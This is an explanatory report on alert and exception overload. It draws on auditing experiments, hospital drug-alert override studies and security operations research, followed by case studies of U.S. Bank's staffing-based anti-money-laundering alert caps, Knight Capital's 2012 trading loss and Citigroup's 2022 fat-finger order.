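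Another way to use unchecked records is to score how unusual each one is and give that score to an ordinary supervised model as an extra input. Vossler, Goldin and Ho report in *Using Anomaly Scores from Unlabeled Data to Improve Supervised Risk Estimation* that this was effective on US tax returns claiming business expenses. The method assumes less about the unchecked records, because the model treats unusualness as a sign of error only if the audited returns support the connection.

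The three payslips that stood out could easily be the only errors among the 50, and the other 47 may be ordinary bonuses. Opening five of the 47 would take less than two hours. If all five were correct, the department could drop the rule before it added 47 false positives to the queue.

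## How auditors respond when most exceptions are false

The calculations so far mostly assume that reviewers examine the two-thousandth exception as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted this, and Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, tested it on practising auditors.

One study examined how skeptical auditors were towards red flags from data analytic tools. A red flag is a sign of a possible misstatement, meaning a wrong figure in a company's accounts. Professional skepticism means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. The researchers varied how often the red flags were false, and also examined consistent rewards for skepticism. Their "false positive rate" is evidently the share of exceptions that prove harmless, since they equate a higher rate with a lower chance that investigating will find a misstatement.

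The auditors were less skeptical when false positives were more common. Consistent rewards made them significantly more skeptical only when false positives were less common, so rewards had no significant effect in the conditions that most resemble exception overload. The result is still somewhat provisional, as Brazel's CV, which includes publications from 2025, lists the study as a working paper that the team is preparing to submit to a journal for the third time.

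### What happens to auditors who investigate for nothing

An auditor who follows up a red flag may go over budget and annoy the client, and usually finds an innocent explanation. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, call this "costly skepticism", meaning appropriate follow-up that incurs costs but finds no misstatement. In earlier experiments, supervisors discouraged it even when they agreed it was appropriate. They gave no credit for it even if the auditor had asked for approval first or had explained the extra hours in the budget file. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the finding that supervisors judge skepticism by its outcome, and tested a remedy that failed.

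Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested rewards as a solution in an experiment with 112 audit seniors. Each senior read a case in which they were new to the client and had already followed up something that turned out to be harmless. In the case, the supervisor gave half of the seniors a good evaluation for this and the other half a middling one. The seniors then examined the client's sales, which had grown in line with the industry although the number of customers and similar measures had shown a minor, moderate or severe fall. The main measure of skepticism was whether the senior concluded that the sales account needed more investigation.

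The reward backfired because seniors saw the good evaluation as luck that was unlikely to recur, which made them less willing to take another risk. Rewarded seniors recognised that a severe fall in customers contradicted the sales figure, but they were no more likely to investigate a severe fall than a minor one. They were also less willing to tell their manager about it.

A supervisor who credits every appropriate follow-up, whatever it finds, should remove the impression that rewards depend on luck. Seniors who had been rewarded this way in their own careers were more motivated to be skeptical, but they still had the urge to quit while ahead. NC State (2021), Brazel's university, describes a further experiment with 71 students, in which a consistently supportive supervisor increased follow-up of red flags. This is weaker evidence about working auditors because students have no career history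 with a firm.

Firms may find it hard to get supervisors to reward skepticism consistently. In a survey of 127 audit supervisors, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that supervisors gave better evaluations for costly skepticism when they expected their own superiors to reward them for it. A firm therefore has to change what its senior people reward before it can expect much from its supervisors. The researchers also suggest changing the training, because firms teach skepticism with cases that contain misstatements. Trainees never practise the far more common situation of doing everything right and finding nothing.

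### When a reward is worth having

A simple calculation shows why rewards might fail just where false positives are most common. Let *p* be the chance that a red flag is real, *B* the credit an auditor gets for finding a misstatement, *s* the credit for a follow-up that finds nothing, and *c* the cost of following up. An auditor who weighs only these will investigate if:

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*s* > *c*

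Suppose following up on a red flag takes an hour, and finding a misstatement earns credit that the auditor values at ten hours. If a fruitless follow-up earns no credit, the auditor investigates only when more than 10% of flags are real. If it earns half an hour of credit, the threshold falls to about 5.3%. The auditor would then investigate flags from a tool that is right 8% of the time, but still not those from the 60-day duplicate rule, which has a precision of 4.3%, because an hour spent on them would earn only 0.91 hours of credit on average.

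These values are invented, but the pattern matches what Barr-Pulliam and colleagues observed. A firm could raise *s* to a full hour, which would make following up worthwhile at any precision. But an overloaded team would then be rewarded for investigating every exception, which it doesn't have the hours to do. Xiaoxing Li, in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey*, concludes from the experiment that the primary solution is to reduce false positives. That seems right, though Li expects the technical work to be complex and calls for research on ways to motivate auditors in the meantime.

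The calculation also shows that a decision can be sensible for the auditor but bad for the firm. If missing a misstatement is as bad for the firm as losing 100 hours of work, the firm should want auditors to investigate every red flag with more than a 1% chance of being real. An auditor who investigates only flags with more than a 10% chance will ignore many of these.

Reviewers may also care less about a test that someone else built. Li, Brazel and colleagues, in *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, attribute this to a lack of psychological ownership. In their experiment with 173 auditors, those who inherited a test were less likely to follow up its red flag than those who had helped develop it (NC State, 2025). Giving auditors a memo explaining the test raised the follow-up rate, but only to 34%. This probably affects monitoring teams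 even more than auditors, because most people who review exceptions work with inherited rules. It also supports Best and colleagues' advice that every test needs an owner.

### Discounting or inattention

Lower skepticism can reflect either discounting or inattention. A reviewer who has learned that only one exception in 23 is real may discount them, requiring stronger signs before spending 20 minutes on one. This can be a good use of time. An inattentive reviewer has stopped looking properly and closes exceptions out of habit.

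The number of exceptions a reviewer closes doesn't show whether the reviewer screened them or picked at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive the 60-day rule's 2,088 exceptions, 90 of them real. Both close 80% after a glance and investigate the other 418. One reviewer notices how similar the invoice numbers are, while the other notices nothing and so in effect chooses at random which exceptions to investigate.

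| | Discounting | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions investigated | 418 | 418 |
| Real duplicates investigated | 60 | 18 |
| Real duplicates closed at a glance | 30 | 72 |
| Share of investigated exceptions that are real | 14% | 4.3% |

The most direct way to tell discounting from inattention is to recheck exceptions that reviewers have closed. A random sample of 400 from the 1,670 that each reviewer closed would contain about seven duplicates for the discounting reviewer and 17 for the inattentive one. Rechecking a sample that size takes 133 hours per reviewer, so most departments would do better to plant known duplicates in the queue, some obvious and some subtle. Discounting reviewers should catch nearly all of the obvious ones, while inattentive reviewers should miss both kinds about equally often.

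A change in precision also helps show why reviewers dismiss exceptions. If a department improves its rule so that one exception in six is real, and tells its reviewers, those who were discounting exceptions because most were false should soon investigate more, while those who were closing them out of habit may carry on as before.

Neither inattention nor sensible use of time fully explains the auditors' behavior in the experiments. The rewarded seniors noticed the severe red flags but didn't investigate them more readily than minor ones. They apparently expected trouble if they acted, and follow-up tests showed that they thought skepticism would have serious negative consequences in the severe case.

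The University of Illinois describes another experiment in which a simple prompt helped experienced auditors detect fraud, while students who received the same prompt still did no better than chance. Hobson, one of the researchers, thinks very experienced auditors subconsciously try to avoid false positives. If so, they have the skill but have learned not to use it. A monitoring team could then improve detection with little effort by prompting its auditors, but the prompt may stop working after many repetitions.

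### Warnings that clinicians override

Hospitals provide far more data on people who see warnings all day. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as a patient's allergy or a clash between two drugs, and they can accept or override each warning. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, physicians at two university hospitals overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts (93%), including 1,183 of 1,302 allergy alerts (91%). At two large academic medical centres, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share doctors accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

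These rates don't show that the doctors had stopped paying attention. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, mentions a large medical centre where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were judged clinically insignificant in a retrospective check. A perfectly attentive doctor would have overridden about 44 of every 48 alerts, roughly the same rate as at the two university hospitals.

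Researchers still disagree about how to use the term "alert fatigue". *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another recent review, includes high override rates in the definition. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* treats an override only as an action, which may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. The second usage is better because the first would count an attentive doctor as fatigued for overriding many alerts with good reason. The same review recommends tracking the reasons for overrides, response times and later safety instead of relying on a single rate. An audit department could do much the same if reviewers recorded why they closed each exception.

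Someone also has to judge whether exceptions were closed for good reasons. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* is a systematic review of research on the equivalent question in medicine, whether clinicians override alerts appropriately. Its search covered publications from 2000 to April 2019.

Interviews can reveal disregard for alerts that numbers would miss. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a clinician who considered the alerts ineffective: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". The clinician may well be right about most of the alerts, but has in effect switched them all off, as auditors in the Siemens pilot could do with groups of checks. A real warning would go unread, as has happened on trading desks.

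### The number of alerts and the share that are false

Xiaoxing Li discusses having too many exceptions and having too many false ones as separate problems, which may affect reviewers differently. A large number of exceptions exceeds the budget and overloads reviewers with information, which can make their decisions worse. When a large share of the exceptions are false, reviewers are less motivated to investigate any of them.

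In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used electronic health records to test two possible mechanisms for alert fatigue. One was cognitive overload from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones. The other was desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. According to the review that describes the medical centre with 48 alerts per admission, Ancker and colleagues showed that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per patient visit.

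Similarly, in a study of UK hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the study measured everyone only once and relied partly on nurses' self-reports. Wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients and busier staff.

The hospital studies suggest that people respond differently depending on how many alerts they get, and the experiment on auditors suggests that the share of false ones also matters. The two effects can rarely be separated in real workplaces. When the medical centre withdrew and redesigned its system, the number of alerts fell by 75%, which would leave about 12 per admission, and clinicians accepted the alerts more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the share that mattered rose from 8% to about 32%. Either the smaller number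 of alerts or the larger share that mattered could explain the improvement.

The software that security analysts use to detect network intrusions also often has false alarm rates above 95%, according to *Cry Wolf (2020)*. The paper notes that few quantitative experiments have studied the analysts themselves, and it introduces a platform for such experiments and a dataset of real alarms from a university's network.

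*SAIBERSOC (2020)* describes an experiment with two versions of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Both versions showed analysts the same alerts related to the attack, but one showed fewer irrelevant alerts. The researchers expected analysts using that version to be better at identifying an attack but no better at investigating it. This would mean that false alerts make a fault harder to notice without impairing the skill of examining it. However, that version also had fewer alerts in total, so a better result could come from the lower number or from the higher proportion of relevant alerts.

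A department with a ranked queue could fairly easily separate the effect of false exceptions from the effect of their number. In the earlier example, one in six of the 313 highest-ranked exceptions is a duplicate, compared with one in 23 of a random 313. The department could plant the same ten duplicates in each set and give the sets to two groups of reviewers. If the groups caught equally many of the planted duplicates, the share of false exceptions would matter little. A third group reviewing all 2,088 exceptions, which have the same precision as the random set, would show the effect of number.

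### What a one-off task can't show

An experiment that lasts about an hour can show how auditors respond to a tool they believe is often wrong, which is closer to discounting, but it can't show fatigue that builds up over months. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that frequent false exceptions lower skepticism, but it doesn't show how a department's reviewers will behave after a year.

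The participants also had prior audit experience. In the study with 112 seniors, 26% said they had never detected a material misstatement, one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite research that found no misstatement in nearly 60% of 160 audit samples from 51 engagements. Auditors who have spent years finding nothing may respond to a false-positive rate differently from new reviewers, who still have to learn that rate from the exceptions they review.

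Early luck could have a lasting effect on those new reviewers. At a precision of 4.3%, about one reviewer in nine will find no real fault in the first 50 exceptions, and at 1%, six in ten will find none. A manager can correct their impression by telling them the measured precision, but "4.3% are real" and "95.7% are false" could easily lead reviewers to put in different amounts of effort. Brazel's CV lists an unpublished study of this kind of framing, and another of skepticism among auditors tired from the busy season.

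Differences between the jobs also limit how well these findings apply to employees who review exceptions. An external auditor who investigates a harmless red flag goes over budget, whereas for these employees the investigation is budgeted work, so the effect of rewards may transfer less well than the effect of false positives. Clinicians see alerts while doing something else for a patient, which probably makes them quicker to dismiss a warning than someone working through a queue at a desk.

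The allergy alerts cover nine years, but the drugs, the staff and perhaps the warnings changed in that time, so overrides may have risen because the alerts got worse. To measure fatigue, a department would have to follow the same reviewers from their first month, keep the number and precision of the exceptions steady, and plant a few equally difficult faults every month. Fatigue would show up as reviewers catching fewer of those faults over time.

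## How U.S. Bank limited alerts to what its staff could review

From at least 2009 until 2014, managers at U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, set their anti-money-laundering software to raise only about as many alerts as the staff could review. They did this although the bank's own tests showed how much suspicious activity it was missing.

Most of the record dates from February 2018, when the bank settled with the government. The U.S. Department of Justice published a statement of facts that the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as accurate. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adds detail on the reports the bank failed to file. FinCEN is the part of the U.S. Treasury that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law against money laundering.

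### From a transaction to a report

The Act requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. In practice an alert counts as real if it leads to a report.

U.S. Bank had used a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace since 2004. One of its tools, the Security Blanket, gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer. In 2005 the bank began adding fixed rules called Queries. Banks must report cash dealings above $10,000 in a day, so a Query might look for customers who repeatedly deposit $9,500. An investigator who received an alert reviewed the account, could ask the branch about anything odd, and then closed the alert or filed a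 suspicious activity report.

Alert review could fail even without a cap, as it did with one alert from April 2011. SearchSpace flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran a business making short-term, high-interest loans. The analyst found 17 withdrawals in about three months, the largest for $250,000, and asked the branch to explain. A branch employee replied that he was hesitant to contact the customer because the relationship was so valuable. The analyst tried another division but, with a 30-day deadline approaching, closed the alert without a report before anyone there had answered. Tucker was later convicted of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering. His lending business took in more than $2 billion between 2008 and 2012, and most of the money went through U.S. Bank.

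### Limits that followed the headcount

When the bank installed SearchSpace, the vendor recommended setting the Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of one for every transaction above a certain score. With a fixed number, the cut-off score depends on what else happened that month. If 500 transactions score above 90 in March and 1,000 do in April, a bank that takes the top 500 each month would investigate all of those transactions in March but only half of them in April.

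The monthly number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. In internal memos, the bank justified the cuts by saying that Queries were more likely to detect suspicious activity, so investigators should concentrate on those. That is a reasonable argument, but the bank also capped the six Queries, out of 22, that produced the most alerts, and the minutes record no reason for those caps.

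For several Queries on wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate, which the bank called triage. In June 2013 more than 57,000 customers triggered a wire alert (the count may include some twice), and fewer than 100 of them got a review. A team of 30 could not have read that many alerts, and a rule that flags so many customers probably needs narrowing. But the bank had no written procedure for triage until its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked about it in April 2014.

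The bank also blocked new Query alerts on an account for 90 days after a Query flagged it, however suspicious the later activity was. An account that triggered an alert over a few cash deposits on 2 January could send large wires abroad in February without triggering another. Some limit on repeat alerts is sensible, since in the Siemens example one approved setting could raise an alarm every night for a year. But nobody at U.S. Bank checked whether the new activity was a repeat. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 found that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

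U.S. Bank limited alerts mainly because it had too few staff to review them. It had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when it held over $340 billion in assets. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in an internal document that alert limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering (AML) program wrote to the chief compliance officer that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports that year than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff, and that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". He asked for a meeting and got no reply. He wrote again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

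In July 2010 the AML officer's staff proposed reviewing every customer whose records the authorities had demanded through a subpoena or other legal process, which they expected to add 340 alerts a month. He answered that this was not practical "UNTIL the staff is there to work them". A grand jury subpoena is a strong reason to review an account, and a bank can identify these customers without monitoring software.

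### What the bank found below its thresholds

From at least 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several Queries. Each month, staff took a small sample of items that fell less than 10% outside the alert threshold, investigated them as if they were alerts, and counted how many led to a suspicious activity report.

By October 2009 staff had tested 47 items that year and filed reports on 17. The AML officer's memo gives the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%, so at least one of his figures is wrong. Either rate is high for items that the system had not selected for review. He warned that a regulator could "very easily argue" that the bank should investigate more alerts.

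In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported how often items sampled from just below the alert thresholds had led to suspicious activity reports. Over the past year, the rates had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four Queries tested, and FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. Few of these items should lead to reports if a threshold sits where suspicious activity tails off, so the bank's thresholds were excluding a substantial amount of suspicious activity.

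Members of the bank's tuning committee, which set the thresholds, wanted to lower them but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank instead stopped testing for suspicious activity below the thresholds. The employee who wrote the minutes recorded that most of the customers identified by the tests would eventually move above the threshold and be reviewed in the ordinary course. The analysis behind that claim used a small sample in which fewer than half did so, and it ignored how long the rest would wait. He left out the real reason, that the tests kept finding suspicious activity the bank was not going to investigate, and he knew that the OCC could ask to see the minutes.

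### Keeping it from the regulator

The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against basing the monitoring on the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that showed monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. However, officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts.

A new AML officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds. Staff had chosen the thresholds to reproduce the old limit, although these looked like the risk-based method that regulators wanted. The system went on raising about 500 alerts a month (between 380 and 610). The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

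The chief compliance officer told his new colleagues that the OCC knew about the alert limits and had at least tacitly approved them. He also removed references to alert caps from a presentation they had prepared for the chief executive. The former AML officer, who had asked for more staff in 2009, told another manager in 2013 that the program was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

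In 2014, a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence of the limits. The bank brought in outside lawyers, who reported to the OCC that November.

### The look-back and the penalties

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank reviewed old transactions without the limits. FinCEN notes that each review covered only six months, a small part of the period. Together, the reviews generated 24,179 new alerts and led to 2,121 late reports on about $719 million of transactions.

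Alert suppression accounted for 1,528 of the late reports (72%) and about $318 million. Poor monitoring of high-risk customers and cash services produced only 162 late reports, but those covered more than $380 million. The remaining 431 concerned Western Union transfers by non-customers, which therefore never went through SearchSpace, so no alert threshold would have caught them.

The penalties are easy to overstate, because several of them overlap:

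| Authority | Announced | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, excluding the OCC's share | $453 million | $453 million |
| OCC | $75 million | $75 million |
| FinCEN | $185 million | $70 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million | $15 million |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* puts its settlement at $528 million, including the OCC's $75 million. FinCEN agreed to treat its $185 million penalty as settled if it received $70 million and the company paid what it owed the Justice Department. The fine announced by the Federal Reserve Board (2018) brings the total to about $613 million. These penalties also cover misconduct other than the alert caps, including the bank's failure to report Tucker in time. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies and agreed to seek their dismissal after two years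 if it complied.

By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts. Hiring earlier would have been much cheaper. At an hour per alert, reviewing the 24,179 alerts would have taken about 29 extra investigators six months, which would have roughly doubled the team the bank had earlier.

In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. In a civil case under the Act, FinCEN can prove that someone acted willfully by showing reckless disregard or willful blindness, without showing that the person knew of the violation or meant any harm. An executive who ignores a memo about dangerously thin staffing therefore risks personal liability. The bank also dismissed the employee who ran SearchSpace and wrote the minutes, and the chief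 compliance officer left after losing control of the program.

### When a higher threshold becomes suppression

Every bank that monitors transactions has to choose alert thresholds, and raising one is often right. The Justice Department's statement summarises what regulators expected of a bank at the time, including the four things that best distinguish tuning thresholds from suppressing alerts.

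| Test | What regulators expected | What U.S. Bank did |
|---|---|---|
| Documented reasons | A record of why the thresholds suit the bank's risks | Gave a reason for fewer Security Blanket alerts, none in the minutes for the Query caps, and a false one for ending the tests |
| Below-threshold testing | Management reviews and tests thresholds | Tested for about five years, then stopped because of the results |
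| Independent review | Someone independent validates the method and its effectiveness | Had the system's manager write the validation and a colleague sign it |
| Risk before staffing | Enough staff for the bank's risks and transaction volume | Set the number of alerts to suit the staff |

The general standard requires threshold testing but does not prescribe the monthly sample that U.S. Bank used. Sampling just below the alert threshold meets this requirement with little work, and the bank needed only 47 items to learn that it had a problem.

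Documentation is the easiest test to fake. The minutes recording the decision to end below-threshold testing included a reason, and someone who read only the minutes might well have accepted it. An independent reviewer could have asked for the analysis behind it. In 2008 the OCC criticised the lack of a proper validation, and in 2010 it told the bank that the person who had since done one was not independent. The manager of SearchSpace kept writing his own validations, and assured the colleague who signed them that he was not "validating anything". He wrote that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

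It is harder to check from outside whether a bank chose a threshold to fit its staff or its risk, because the threshold looks the same either way, as with the 2013 score thresholds. A reviewer could ask whether the bank would lower the threshold if it hired 30 more investigators. If it would, the bank had set the threshold to fit its staff. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless.

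Sweden's pension agency could sensibly start with the records most likely to be wrong, stop when its reviewers ran out of time, and let the cut-off depend on how far they got. U.S. Bank did much the same with the Security Blanket. But while an audit department can decide how many errors in its own records to tolerate, a bank has a legal duty to report what it has reason to suspect, and mostly other people are harmed if it doesn't. A bank therefore has to choose the threshold first and then find enough staff to review the alerts.

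A bank that lowers its alert threshold still has to decide where to stop. Suppose it lowers the threshold in steps, and samples show that 40% of the items in the first band deserve a report, then 15%, 3% and 0.5%. Stopping before the first band would be indefensible, and including the last would require 200 investigations for each report. The expectations in the statement don't include a cutoff rate for the bands in between, but U.S. Bank's staff took rates above 25% as a clear sign that the threshold was too high.

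### The banks' complaint

Banks often argue that most alerts are false and that supervisors reward volume anyway. On the first point, the look-back's 24,179 alerts led to 2,121 reports, or about 8.8%, so roughly 91% of the additional work would have produced nothing to report. The share of useful alerts may be somewhat higher, since one report can cover several alerts. It may also be lower, since a bank under a regulator's order has a strong reason to file when in doubt.

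The 8.8% is compatible with the much higher rates in the below-threshold tests. Those tests covered four Queries and only the items closest to the threshold, while the look-back went further below it and included other kinds of transactions. U.S. Bank was missing a great deal of suspicious activity, but most of the alerts it would have had to review to find all of it were harmless.

A suspicious activity report also records only a suspicion. In 2014 a consultant sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits, and judged 26 of them (38%) "productive or potentially productive", meaning that the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. FinCEN said some of the late reports pointed to troubling potential crimes, but it gave no count of how many helped an investigation, so nobody can tell whether the extra 2,121 reports were worth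 the work.

The second complaint, about supervisors, has some support. FinCEN's case against U.S. Bank rests heavily on reports the bank failed to file, and a bank that files unnecessary reports runs no comparable risk. When FinCEN proposed new program rules in 2024, banks and other commenters said examiners might penalise them for moving resources away from low-risk customers. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, complained in October 2025 of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". These complaints come from interested parties and don't measure how examiners behave. They also wouldn't excuse U.S. Bank, which was cutting back on the alerts that its own tests had found most worth reviewing.

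### Proposed rules and machine learning

US regulators have since moved towards the banks' view. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports, intended to reduce work that doesn't help law enforcement. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader rule on AML programs. Banks would direct more resources to higher-risk than to lower-risk customers and activities, as a 2020 law already envisages, and supervisors would concentrate on significant or systemic failures. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions, according to its summary of the changes (FinCEN, 2026).

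FinCEN's proposal would make some tuning safer for banks. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that FinCEN accepts that a program can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction, and adds that this is consistent with longstanding practice. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) doubts that the rule would change much, since the basic structure of the obligations would stay the same. A bank could more confidently move investigators to more productive alerts, as U.S. Bank claimed in its memos to be doing when it moved them from the Security Blanket to the Queries. A bank that also capped the Queries, ended the tests and hid the limits for years would still be in trouble, because that is surely a systemic failure.

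None of this was binding law by the autumn of 2026. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), dated late October, still describes the agencies' rules as proposals. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the agency issues a final version, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. Enforcement continues, and in August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, the agency's largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Act.

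The proposal also encourages new technology, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026) mentions machine learning and generative AI among the tools that could help a bank show its program is effective. U.S. Bank replaced SearchSpace with a new system, but the Justice Department's account gives only the new system's cost and staffing, not alert counts or precision before and after the change. The bank's staff had earlier found the fixed rules more productive than the Security Blanket's scores for unusual behaviour, which is a small reason for caution.

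A model trained on past dispositions might do better than those scores. But if it had been trained on U.S. Bank's records in 2013 and had treated unopened cases as sound, as the Swedish pension model did, it would have predicted almost no reportable activity among the accounts just below the old limits, where the tests had found such activity about half the time. To train it properly, the bank would have had to investigate a sample of those accounts every month, which it had stopped doing in April 2012.

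## Unread warnings at Knight Capital and Citigroup

U.S. Bank's investigators had 30 days to deal with an alert, but a securities firm may have only minutes, because its trading software keeps buying and selling while someone decides whether a warning matters. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning in 2012, and a London arm of Citigroup lost $48 million in 2022. Both firms' systems had produced warnings early enough to prevent these losses.

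### Ninety-seven emails at Knight

The main account of Knight's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for retail investors, and Knight had written code to let its customers take part.

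The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused Power Peg's flag, a setting on an order that tells the router which function to run. The flag started the new function on servers that had the new code and Power Peg on those that didn't. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the rest.

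Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed orders for pre-market trading, an internal system sent automated emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees had received 97 of them, about one a minute, by the time the market opened at 9:30.

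Knight had not designed these emails as system alerts, nobody was required to act on them, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The wording probably wouldn't have alerted a reader either. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so an email reporting it as disabled could easily look like good news, even though it meant that something had tried to use it.

When the market opened, the eighth server began working on 212 customer orders and could not stop. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion short.

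At the market open, senior staff saw positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen displayed no limits and raised no alerts, so they could tell that Knight had passed the limit only if they already knew what it was. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a failing system. An employee who had understood the emails at 8:30 would also have lacked instructions, but would have had an hour before the market opened to work out what to do.

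The SEC concluded that either a simple second check of the installation or a procedure that made the emails part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the accident. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### A $58 million order that became $444 billion

Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup Global Markets Limited and together fined it about £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees their financial soundness. Each published a *Final Notice* (2024), and the two accounts largely agree.

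On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order software, PTE, accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

By bad luck, the trader then missed the mistake. The trader checked only one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

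PTE had hard blocks, which cancelled an order and which the trader could not override, and soft blocks, which produced a warning the trader could dismiss. The hard blocks applied to single stocks, at $2 billion or 200 million shares each. The soft blocks had much stricter thresholds of $50 million or 30% of average daily trading volume for a single stock, and $100 million for the whole basket. Orders that passed PTE went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, which had its own controls.

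| What happened to the orders | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE cancelled some | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart rejected some at once (closed markets, missing data) | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended some after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm also released each order in small slices over the day, so the firm had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled everything at 09:10, about 14 minutes after trading began. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

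A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped all of it. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had not introduced it in London. CitiSmart also had a control that suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years.

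### 711 warnings, 18 visible lines

The soft blocks did catch the error. PTE opened a pop-up at 08:56 with 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard blocks, and displayed the first 18. Reading the rest meant scrolling through another 39 screens. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom and contained no figure because of the missing price data. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling down.

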